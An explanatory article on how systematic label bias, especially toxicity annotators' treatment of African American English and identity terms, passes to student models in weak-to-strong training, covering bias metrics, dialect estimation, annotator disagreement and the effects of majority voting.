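# Do stronger models amplify or correct systematic bias in their supervisors' labels?

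## What is the difference between random errors and systematic bias in labels?

Many machine-learning models learn from labelled examples. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "toxic" or "harmless" for a social media post, or the better of two chatbot replies. The supervisor supplies the labels, and can be one person, a group of paid annotators or another model. The student is the model that trains on the labels.

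Random label noise consists of errors that nobody could predict from an example's content, such as misclicks, whereas systematic bias consists of errors that follow a pattern in the input and lean in one direction. For example, an annotator might perceive African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, as more hostile than it is. That annotator will repeatedly mark harmless AAE posts as toxic but rarely mark toxic ones as harmless.

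Fairness researchers have long studied what models do with biased labels. The question arose in a new form when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large OpenAI language models on labels from much smaller ones. The large models, or students, usually became more accurate than their supervisors, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. A student that avoids some of its supervisor's mistakes might also avoid its supervisor's bias. But a bias is a regularity in the labels, and models learn regularities during training, so the student might just as well copy the bias or exaggerate it.

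### Equal accuracy, different students

Two equally accurate sets of labels can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple linear classifiers that used a mid-sized language model's internal features for science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any mistake a supervisor made. It copied many of these mistakes and was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. The researchers then randomly flipped true labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's labels. Trained on these, the student scored well above the accuracy of its training labels. The two sets of labels differed only in their error structure, meaning which examples were wrong rather than how many.

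Later experiments also found systematic errors more harmful than random ones. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a text classifier learned from 2,818 examples labelled by a language model. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points, while flipping 20% to an easily confused class lowered it by 7.4. These figures are imprecise because each condition had only one training run. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar result for models learning addition. The models tolerated data with up to 80% random labels, but they did worse on data containing a model's own earlier mistakes than on randomly corrupted data of about the same accuracy.

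Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two theoretical cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when it cannot represent the largest part of the supervisors' error, because that part then drops out in training. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove systematic error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that in statistical analysis, random error mainly makes measurements less reliable, while systematic error can make the conclusions wrong even in large samples.

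### Four kinds of label problem

The words "noise" and "bias" cover at least four situations, and a student's training goes differently in each.

In the textbook version of random noise, with K possible classes and an error rate ε, each label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each of the other classes with probability ε/(K − 1). A slightly richer version lets the rates depend on the true class, so trucks can be mislabeled as automobiles more often than as frogs. In both versions, every picture of a truck has the same chance of being mislabeled.

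Human labeling errors are not purely random, so random noise is mostly a baseline for comparison. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They compared the workers' errors with synthetic errors that had the same class-by-class rates. Within a single class, the human errors depended on the kind of image, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). A standard network also scored 4 to 9 points lower after training on the human labels than after training on the synthetic ones. That gap shrank to about one point on a harder set with a hundred classes, and some noise-resistant training methods removed it.

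**Noise whose rate differs by group.** Here the errors are accidents within each group, but one group gets more of them. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, give a formula for this, and it is easy to apply to toxicity. Let p be the true probability that a post with certain features is toxic. Suppose annotators wrongly mark a share f of a group's harmless posts as toxic and never miss a toxic one. The label will then be "toxic" with probability

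p + f(1 − p).

If f is 30% for AAE posts and 10% for other posts, a student could learn perfectly how likely each post is to be labeled toxic, and mark a post as toxic when that probability passes one half. If it can tell the groups apart, it will mark an AAE post once p passes 0.29, and any other post once p passes 0.44. It will not mark plainly harmless posts in either group, so the bias affects borderline AAE posts. If f exceeds one half for a group, the student will mark every post in that group as toxic. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, use an example of this kind, in which 70% of one group's negative examples are mislabeled and the other group's labels are clean.

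Some errors are tied to a cue in the text. Annotators who treat a certain word as proof of abuse will mislabel nearly every harmless post that contains it. The text then predicts which posts are mislabeled, whereas group-dependent noise only changes how likely errors are. Both are systematic bias, and the distinction between them is less clear for dialect, because dialect is visible in the words. A general reaction to African American English (AAE) raises the error rate for the whole group, while a reaction to one AAE expression ties the errors to that expression.

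Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much the predictability of errors matters. He trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, though smaller models showed no such preference. When one false rule generated all the wrong solutions to a type of problem, models of every size gave the correct solution between 44% and 49%, which amounts to no preference after correcting for answer length. Models did favor the correct solution over one false rule of a different design, so consistency may not fully explain the results.

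**Correct labels in a skewed sample.** Sometimes every label is correct, but mentions of a group happen to coincide with one label in the collected examples. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly 10% of the comments were toxic, this implies that nearly six in ten comments containing "gay" were toxic. Their classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Jigsaw, the Google unit where they worked, met the same problem in its Perspective toxicity model. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, an audit found that most training comments with identity terms (words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim") were labeled "toxic", and that these labels were correct.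 The training set had too few harmless comments using the same words.

Researchers often call this bias as well, although no annotator did anything wrong. Dixon and colleagues say a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. This definition applies whatever the source of the problem, but anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know its source, because relabelling the Wikipedia comments would have changed nothing. The model had learned a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task.

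A skewed sample can also lead to wrong labels when the supervisor is a model trained on that sample. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the standard example of cows, which appear mostly in pastures in photographs, and camels, which appear mostly in deserts. A supervisor trained on such photographs may call a camel in a pasture a cow, even if all the photographs were correctly labelled. Its student then receives labels whose errors depend on the background.

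### Inheriting, amplifying and correcting

Suppose annotators label 1,000 harmless posts in African American English (AAE) and 1,000 harmless posts in white-aligned English, meaning text whose wording resembles that of white American writers. They mark 300 of the AAE posts and 100 of the white-aligned posts as toxic. These numbers are invented, but studies of real toxicity labels have found a difference in the same direction.

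A harmless post marked toxic is a false positive. The annotators' false positive rates are 30% and 10%, so the false positive rate gap is 20 percentage points. A student inherits the bias if its own gap is about as large as the gap in the labels it was trained on, amplifies the bias if its gap is larger, and corrects it if its gap is smaller.

| | AAE posts marked toxic | White-aligned posts marked toxic | Gap (points) |
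| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators' labels | 300 | 100 | 20 |
| Student that inherits | 300 | 100 | 20 |
| Student that amplifies | 500 | 80 | 42 |
| Student that corrects | 90 | 80 | 1 |

The amplifying student does better than the annotators on white-aligned posts. The correcting student still gets 170 harmless posts wrong, but its errors are split almost evenly between the two groups. "About as large" has to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 posts in each group, a 20-point gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a student's gap of 21 points does not count as amplification.

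The result also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. A student that marks 150 AAE posts and 30 white-aligned ones has narrowed the gap to 12 points, but the false positive rate for AAE writers has risen from three times that of the others to five times. Other definitions of amplification include BiasAmp, which compares the association between group and label in the training data with the association in the predictions. For more than two groups, Dixon and colleagues add up the distances between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. That sum depends on the score at which a comment counts as toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, later proposed measures that compare the groups' whole score distributions and need no cut-off.

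All of this assumes that someone knows which posts are harmless. If the biased labels are taken as correct, the annotators in the example have no false positives. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong. Their classifier appears to find 50% of the positive examples in each group, which looks fair. Against the true labels, it finds two thirds of them in the noisy group and half in the clean one. Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, where they planted known biases in a dataset and computed six common fairness measures against the training labels. When the groups also differed in their true rate of positives, most of the measures barely changed in response to biased labels.

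### What "performance gap recovered" leaves out

Weak-to-strong experiments usually report a different measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. Calculating it requires three accuracies: the supervisor's, the student's, and a ceiling, which is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels.

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

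The three accuracies don't show how errors are divided between groups. Suppose the test consists of the 2,000 harmless posts, so that every error is a false positive. The supervisor at 70% makes 600 errors, say 400 on AAE posts and 200 on white-aligned posts, for a gap of 20 points. The student at 80% makes 400 errors, and PGR is 0.5 however those errors are divided. If 200 fall on each group, the gap is zero and the student has corrected the bias. If 300 fall on AAE posts and 100 on white-aligned posts, the gap is still 20 points and the student has inherited the bias. If the split is 390 and 10, the gap grows to 38 points and the student has amplified the bias.

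### Three meanings of "stronger"

A "stronger" student can mean one with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), better pretraining (general training on large amounts of text before training on a particular task), or higher accuracy on the task itself. These tend to rise together. Burns and colleagues compared models from one family by the amount of computation used in pretraining, which ranged over seven orders of magnitude. This measure does not separate a model's size from how long it was trained.

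More pretraining can improve a model without changing its size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the open models Pythia and OLMo through hundreds of copies saved during pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Early copies failed to beat their supervisors, but later copies of the same size succeeded.

Task accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure, but it can hide bias. In Liu and colleagues' theory, both the weak and strong models are expressive enough for the task, but they differ in their pretrained representations. The strong model's representation partly separates the features that determine the answer from those that reveal the group. For example, it partly separates the animal from the pasture, or a post's content from its dialect.

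## How do dialect and identity words bias toxicity labels?

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence of bias against African American English (AAE) in toxicity labels. One of its examples is "I saw his ass yesterday", where "his ass" means "him" in AAE. Jigsaw's Perspective model gave this sentence a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". Perspective was trained on the judgements of crowdworkers who rated comments without knowing anything about who wrote them. Sap and colleagues investigated whether the bias starts with these kinds of judgements.

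They used two collections of tweets that many hate-speech researchers train models on. The Davidson dataset (DWMW17), which Thomas Davidson and three colleagues published in 2017, has 24,783 tweets found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". The Founta dataset (FDCL18), from a team led by Antigoni-Maria Founta, has about 100,000 tweets. Five crowdworkers labelled each one "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

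Neither dataset records the race or dialect of the people who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues used software to estimate the probability that each tweet was in AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. The correlations with the most severe labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful". To check whether any single word explained the results, the researchers excluded the tweets containing a given word, one word at a time. Almost all the correlations remained, but the one for "hateful" fell to 0.05 without the tweets that used a reclaimed form of the n-word.

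### How software estimates a tweet's dialect

The software comes from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They collected 59.2 million location-tagged tweets sent in 2013 by 2.8 million people in the United States. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they then averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user tweeted from.

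Next they fitted a topic model, which treats each text as a mixture of several vocabularies. Here there were four vocabularies, one for each census group. The fitting procedure goes through the tweets again and again, and assigns each word to vocabulary k with a probability proportional to

(how common the word is in vocabulary k) × (nₖ + απₖ).

In this formula, nₖ is the number of other words in the tweet currently assigned to vocabulary k, πₖ is the group's share of the user's neighbourhood, and α is a constant that Blodgett and colleagues set to 10. Since their tweets averaged about nine words, the neighbourhood counts for roughly as much as all the other words in the tweet. Words typical of Black neighbourhoods gradually collect in one vocabulary. A tweet from such a neighbourhood can still get a low AAE probability if its words are more typical of other places. When researchers apply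 the finished model to tweets without a location, it calculates the probability from the words alone.

The vocabulary matches what linguists know about AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, and 30 were at least as common in the AAE vocabulary as in the others. "Sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as common. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", appeared 12 times as often in tweets by the users with the highest AAE scores as in a white-aligned comparison set.

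It is less clear how well the model identifies people. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" for an author's demographics. In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) object that census figures go out of date, that people who share their location are not typical Twitter users, and that people tweet away from home. They asked about 4,000 Twitter users for their race and tested classifiers built on Blodgett's data against the answers. Given one African American user and one other user, the better of these classifiers ranked the African American user higher 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A classifier trained on the survey did so 87% of the time.

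Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's AAE score and its author's self-reported race. Some of this mismatch is not an error, because many African Americans do not write in AAE and some people who do are not African American. But non-Black users also imitate AAE online, often inaccurately, according to *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognising dialect from written text "tricky and contended".

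Errors in the dialect estimates could make the gap in toxicity labels between the two groups look smaller or larger than it is. Errors unrelated to toxicity mix the groups together and make a real gap look smaller. But some of the words that raise a tweet's AAE score are swear words, which also attract toxic labels. People who swear in a certain style may therefore count as AAE writers, which would make the gap look larger. Comparing tweets by their writers' self-reported race avoids this problem.

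### Classifiers trained on the labels

Sap and colleagues made that comparison by training a classifier on each dataset, using a type of recurrent neural network that is tiny by current standards. They tested each one on held-out tweets from its own dataset, on 56 million tweets from Blodgett's collection, and on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's survey.

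| Tweets | Trained on Davidson: "offensive" | Trained on Founta: "abusive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out tweets without that label, AAE vs white-aligned | 46.3% vs 9.0% | 26.0% vs 4.5% |
| Blodgett's collection, AAE vs white-aligned | 38.7% vs 18.5% | 24.6% vs 11.4% |
| Survey participants, African American vs white | 20.0% vs 13.5% | 10.8% vs 7.4% |

The top row gives false positive rates, and the other rows give the average probability that the classifier assigned to the label. In Blodgett's collection, AAE tweets were about twice as likely as white-aligned ones to be classified as offensive or abusive. When tweets were grouped by their authors' self-reported race, the ratio was about 1.5. A smaller ratio is expected because many tweets by Black authors are not in AAE. This gap does not depend on the dialect software, but it does depend on the assumption that tweets are equally toxic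 on average across dialects, which Sap and colleagues state in a footnote but did not test.

The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset was also more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), even though its false positive rate for AAE was five times as high. The annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets as toxic, so a classifier that did the same was usually scored as correct.

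### Why label rates alone do not prove bias

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) compares how often annotators gave a toxic label of any kind to tweets in African American English (AAE) and to other tweets. In the Davidson dataset, they gave one to 98% of AAE tweets and 80% of other tweets. The rates were 84% and 26% in the Founta dataset, and 50% and 24% in a third dataset, about harassment, which had only 92 AAE tweets.

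These gaps are large, but they could come from wrong labels, an unusual selection of tweets, or both. The formula from the previous section, p + f(1 − p), gives a group's toxic label rate if p is the share of its tweets that are truly toxic and f is the share of its harmless tweets that are labelled toxic. If 26% of the Founta tweets in each group are truly toxic, annotators must have mislabelled 78% of the harmless AAE tweets to produce the 84% toxic label rate for AAE. If 84% of the AAE tweets are truly toxic, annotators mislabelled none of the harmless ones.

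The second possibility is more plausible than it sounds because the tweets weren't a random sample. Davidson's team searched for Hatebase terms, so harmless AAE tweets without those terms couldn't enter the dataset. The search may have picked up unusually abusive AAE tweets, or friendly ones that contain a reclaimed slur. It also left very few harmless AAE tweets to study. In Halevy and colleagues' test set, only 2.5% of the 502 AAE tweets, about a dozen, were labeled harmless, so misclassifying one more of them raises the false positive rate by about eight percentage points.

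Harris and colleagues explain that "offensive" in the Davidson dataset covers any text with profanity, whether or not it hurts anybody. An annotator who marks "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive may therefore be following the definition correctly. The error comes later, when somebody merges "offensive" and "hate speech" into a single toxic class and uses it to decide which posts to remove. The share of tweets labeled "hate speech" alone is slightly lower for AAE tweets (4%) than for others (6%).

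### Telling annotators about the dialect

One way to rule out selection is to keep the tweets the same and change what the annotators know. Sap and colleagues did this with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. Another group also saw the software's estimate of its dialect, and a third saw a note about the author's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings per group. The results for AAE tweets were:

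| Share answering "yes" | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the drops except the one from 26.9% to 23.2% were statistically significant. Every group rated the same tweets, so the selection of tweets cannot explain the drops. The labels therefore depend partly on what annotators know about the writer, and the annotators of the original datasets did not have this information.

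The experiment did not test knowledge of the dialect by itself, though, because the instructions for the two informed groups also said that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. They gave the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as examples of words that are harmless in AAE. The workers, about three quarters of whom were white, may have changed their ratings because of this explanation. Sap and colleagues raise the possibility that the workers instead did not want to seem prejudiced. The published results cover only AAE tweets, so they do not show whether similar instructions would have lowered the toxicity ratings of other tweets.

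The experiment also doesn't show that the lower figures are correct. Some of the tweets came from the hateful and abusive categories, and informed workers may have excused a few that deserved the label. The safest reading is that annotators who see only the text call more AAE tweets offensive than annotators who know how to interpret them.

Language models now do much of this annotation work, and they seem to show the same bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, and 18 of them rated AAE texts as more toxic than texts in standard American English. The average difference in toxicity ratings was small (0.09) compared with the difference for professional tone (0.77), on which all 19 models rated AAE lower. Replacing human supervisors with models is therefore unlikely to remove the bias on its own.

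### Is it the dialect or a few words?

Harris and colleagues tested whether classifiers react to a dialect in general or to particular expressions. They trained two classifiers built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, one on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, and ran them on AAE tweets. Then they took tweets with swear words and swapped in milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". The share that the Davidson classifier labeled offensive fell from 96% to 64%, and the share that the Founta classifier labeled hateful fell from 28% to 5%.

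Swear words clearly matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a check of 50 edited tweets, only 78% had no swear words left and still meant the same thing. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*. They broadly confirmed the result but found that the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the swear words.

Among AAE tweets, grammar made little difference. Tweets with the habitual "be" or similar markers were labeled "offensive" about 28% of the time, as were AAE tweets in general. The comparison included only AAE tweets, so it does not show how the same sentences would be labeled in standard grammar. The evidence suggests that much of the bias in these classifiers is tied to vocabulary, but an unknown share is not.

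### Identity terms: correct labels, skewed sample

Identity terms can produce the same kind of false positive without any dispute over the labels, as "gay" did in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied. For any other term, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing it that are toxic:

P(toxic | term) = P(toxic) × P(term | toxic) / P(term).

About 10% of the comments in the collection were labeled toxic. "Queer" appeared in 0.30% of those and in 0.06% of all comments, so about half of the comments containing it were labeled toxic. The same calculation gives about 40% for "homosexual", 20% for "muslim", 12% for "black" and less than the 10% average for "heterosexual".

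Without changing any labels, Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly. They also balanced the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. The total differences between the terms' false positive rates fell by 29%, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. This is good evidence that the skewed sample caused part of the bias, although most of the bias remained after the fix.

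The skew varies between datasets. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports correlations with toxic labels in the Founta dataset of only 0.04 for neutral identity terms and 0.67 for swear words. A classifier trained on this dataset wrongly marked as toxic 10% of the harmless tweets with neutral identity terms and 65% of those with swear words.

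### Different tests and different remedies

Identity-term bias is fairly easy to test because sentences such as "I am a gay man" are clearly harmless. Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 examples by inserting 51 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". The correct label for each template is the same for every term, so any difference in a model's output between terms is the model's error.

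No such template settles the question for dialect. A tester can pair an AAE sentence with its standard equivalent, but somebody still has to judge whether the AAE sentence is offensive, and that is the judgement in doubt. It varies with the annotator as well as with the instructions. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) links high toxicity ratings of AAE posts to annotators' racist beliefs. A better test is to have people who know the dialect relabel the same tweets. If they agree with the original labels, the gap comes from the selection of tweets. If they mark far fewer AAE tweets as toxic, at least part of the gap comes from the original annotators.

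The remedies differ for the same reason. Adding harmless examples helps with identity terms because the labels there are not in question. Adding AAE tweets would help much less if the same annotators labelled them with the same instructions, since the new labels would repeat the old errors. Zhou and colleagues found that correcting the labels reduced dialect bias more than trying to debias a model trained on the original labels. They had a language model translate AAE tweets with toxic labels into white-aligned English, and changed the label to harmless if a classifier judged the translation harmless. They present this method as a proof of concept, and it depends on both the translation and the classifier being right.

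Reclaimed slurs may need both remedies. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses HateCheck, a set of test sentences that includes "We fought hard for queer rights" alongside a hateful sentence with the same word. Four systems tested in 2021 got only 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed-slur sentences right. To improve on this, a trainer needs more examples of friendly uses of such words in the data, and annotators who can recognise them as friendly.

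## When annotators disagree, whose label is the error?

A student can only correct a bias if a correct label exists. Nobody disputes the label for "I am a gay man", but annotators often disagree about posts in African American English (AAE) or posts with reclaimed slurs. When a student departs from the majority label on such posts, it has either corrected a bias or made a new mistake, depending on why the annotators disagree. Researchers give three main explanations for the disagreement.

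The oldest view is that disagreement is noise. On this view, each post has one true label, and annotators sometimes miss it because they are tired, careless or confused. Combining several labels removes most of these errors. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, at least two are right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. A student that disagrees with the majority is then probably wrong, though it may be right in some of the other 10.4% of cases.

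Annotators may also disagree because some know more than others and are better placed to recognise the true label. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that "bias" can mean either statistical deviation or prejudice. If the average label counts as the truth, an annotator far from the average is statistically biased. But that annotator may belong to the community in question and know the context, in which case the average label may be the prejudiced one. A student model that departs from the majority could then be right about a whole class of posts, as long as it moves towards the annotators who know more.

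Finally, the difference may be legitimate. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) gives the example of annotators who agree that an insult to women is sexist but disagree about whether religious advice on how women should dress is sexist. People can understand such a question fully and still answer it differently, so there may be no true label. In that case, a student that departs from the majority gives the label other people would give, and somebody has to decide whose judgement it should follow.

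### How much of the disagreement is noise?

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling errors into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and momentary slips. Asking the same person to label an item twice helps separate slips from stable tendencies, because a slip is unlikely to happen again.

Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether its comments were sexist. The three annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. When 96 comments came up a second time, annotators repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time on average.

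Suppose slips were the only cause of disagreement, so that every annotator had the same probability e of calling a given comment sexist. One annotator's two answers would differ with probability 2e(1 − e), and three annotators would fail to agree with probability 3e(1 − e). The second probability is 1.5 times the first, however difficult the comment is. Since annotators changed 6.6% of their answers, slips should have split them on about 10% of comments, but they split on 34%. The sample of repeated comments is small, and some annotators may have remembered their first answer, but most of the disagreement seems to come from lasting differences between people.

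*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of preference judgements about chatbot replies, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

However, asking annotators the same question twice cannot show whether they disagree because some know less or because they legitimately differ. An annotator who misunderstands an AAE expression will probably mislabel it both times, and one who understands it and finds it offensive will also repeat their label.

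### Annotators' beliefs and politics

If prejudice explains the toxic labels on AAE posts, annotators with more racist beliefs should give more of them. *Annotators with Attitudes* tested this in two online studies. In the first, 641 Americans (85% white and 13% Black, 59% liberal and 29% conservative) rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five were vulgar, with no overlap. The participants also answered questions from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. The correlations were:

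| Rating | With racist beliefs | With conservative politics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Black posts: offensive | −0.51 | −0.37 |
| Anti-Black posts: racist | −0.57 | −0.44 |
| AAE posts: offensive | not significant | not significant |
| AAE posts: racist | 0.09 | 0.08 (borderline) |

Participants' racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but for less than 1% of the variation for AAE posts. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

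The second study was closer to ordinary annotation work. A pool of 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post got six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black participants. This time AAE posts could contain swear words and slurs. Conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. Racist beliefs had a borderline link with offensiveness ratings and no significant link with racism ratings. Conservatives differed most on AAE posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word, which they rated as considerably more racist.

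Annotators' beliefs matter a great deal for anti-Black posts, which people with the most racist beliefs are the least likely to rate as offensive, but they explain much less of the reaction to African American English (AAE). Ordinary annotators rated AAE tweets as less offensive once they had information about the dialect and how to interpret it, which suggests that the bias comes more from missing knowledge than from hostility. Removing prejudiced annotators would therefore probably leave most of the AAE bias in place.

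### Labels from inside and outside the group

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how members of a group (the in-group) and other people (the out-group) judge posts about that group. They used 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, and 4,302 longer versions in which a language model had added a comment before and after the statement. Each item got three in-group and three out-group ratings. Every annotator rated whether the post would be toxic to the group it targets on a scale from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

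The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of the posts. Some of this is chance, since two three-person panels from the same group would also disagree on some posts. But the differences leaned in one direction, with the out-group more often calling a post toxic when the in-group found it harmless, particularly for posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, though, the out-group more often missed harm that the in-group saw.

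Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on different labels and tested it on 669 other posts.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy against in-group labels |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

The in-group model beat the pooled one by about two posts, too few to mean anything. It beat the out-group model by about 19 posts, but the test labels favoured it because they also came from the in-group. If the two groups differ on 27.5% of the test posts as well, a student that reproduced the out-group's judgement perfectly would score only 72.5% on this test. A fairer comparison would score all three models against both sets of labels.

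In-group labels are still a reasonable choice for this test because the question was whether a post would be toxic to a particular group, and members of that group are likely to know more about that. But the accuracies cannot confirm that they know more. The posts were also about the groups rather than by them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to label AAE.

Group membership does not settle whose label is wrong either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of communities that have reclaimed slurs to judge posts containing those words, with 100 posts per slur. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.21 for a sexist one. The sample is small and the posts came with little context, but these annotators had no shared in-group view that a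 student model could learn. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, likewise warn against inferring one person's judgement from a group's average.

### What a majority vote does to a minority view

Most datasets settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose that one in five annotators knows AAE well and always recognises harmless AAE posts, while the other four always mark them as toxic. The dataset's makers assign three annotators at random to each of 1,000 harmless AAE posts. On average, the votes come out as follows:

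| Annotators on the panel who know AAE | Posts | Majority label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 512 | toxic |
| One | 384 | toxic |
| Two | 96 | harmless |
| Three | 8 | harmless |

The individual annotators gave the toxic label 80% of the time, but the majority vote gives it to 896 of the 1,000 posts, or 89.6%. Voting makes the more common answer even more common. The same effect made the majority more reliable when errors were independent, but here it amplifies the bias before any student begins training.

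The vote also makes the better annotators look worse. An annotator who knows AAE is in the majority only if at least one of the other two panel members knows it too, which happens 36% of the time. An annotator who doesn't know AAE is in the majority 96% of the time. A quality check that removes people who often disagree with the others would remove the ones who are right. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practices, criticizes agreement scores on the same grounds, since they rise when a dataset's makers discard dissenting annotators or labels.

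A student that marked all 1,000 posts as harmless would score 10.4% against the majority labels, and one that marked them all as toxic would score 89.6%. This matters because, according to Fleisig and colleagues, even researchers who study disagreement mostly evaluate their models against averaged labels.

Models can also score similarly against majority labels while making different errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared GPT-5.6 Terra, which received only instructions and a few examples, with a small Arabic model trained on comments from their dataset. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and the small model 0.77 on a measure that gives equal weight to sexist and harmless comments. But GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag harmless comments about gender, such as religious advice on modesty, while the small model tended to miss implicit sexism.

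### Training without a vote

The simplest alternative is to train on the proportion of annotators who chose each label. If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, the student's target is two thirds. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on these "soft labels", the models matched the annotators more closely on disputed comments but less closely on unanimous ones. Soft labels would not fix the AAE example. The average target there is 80% toxic, so a student that flags anything above 50% would still flag every post.

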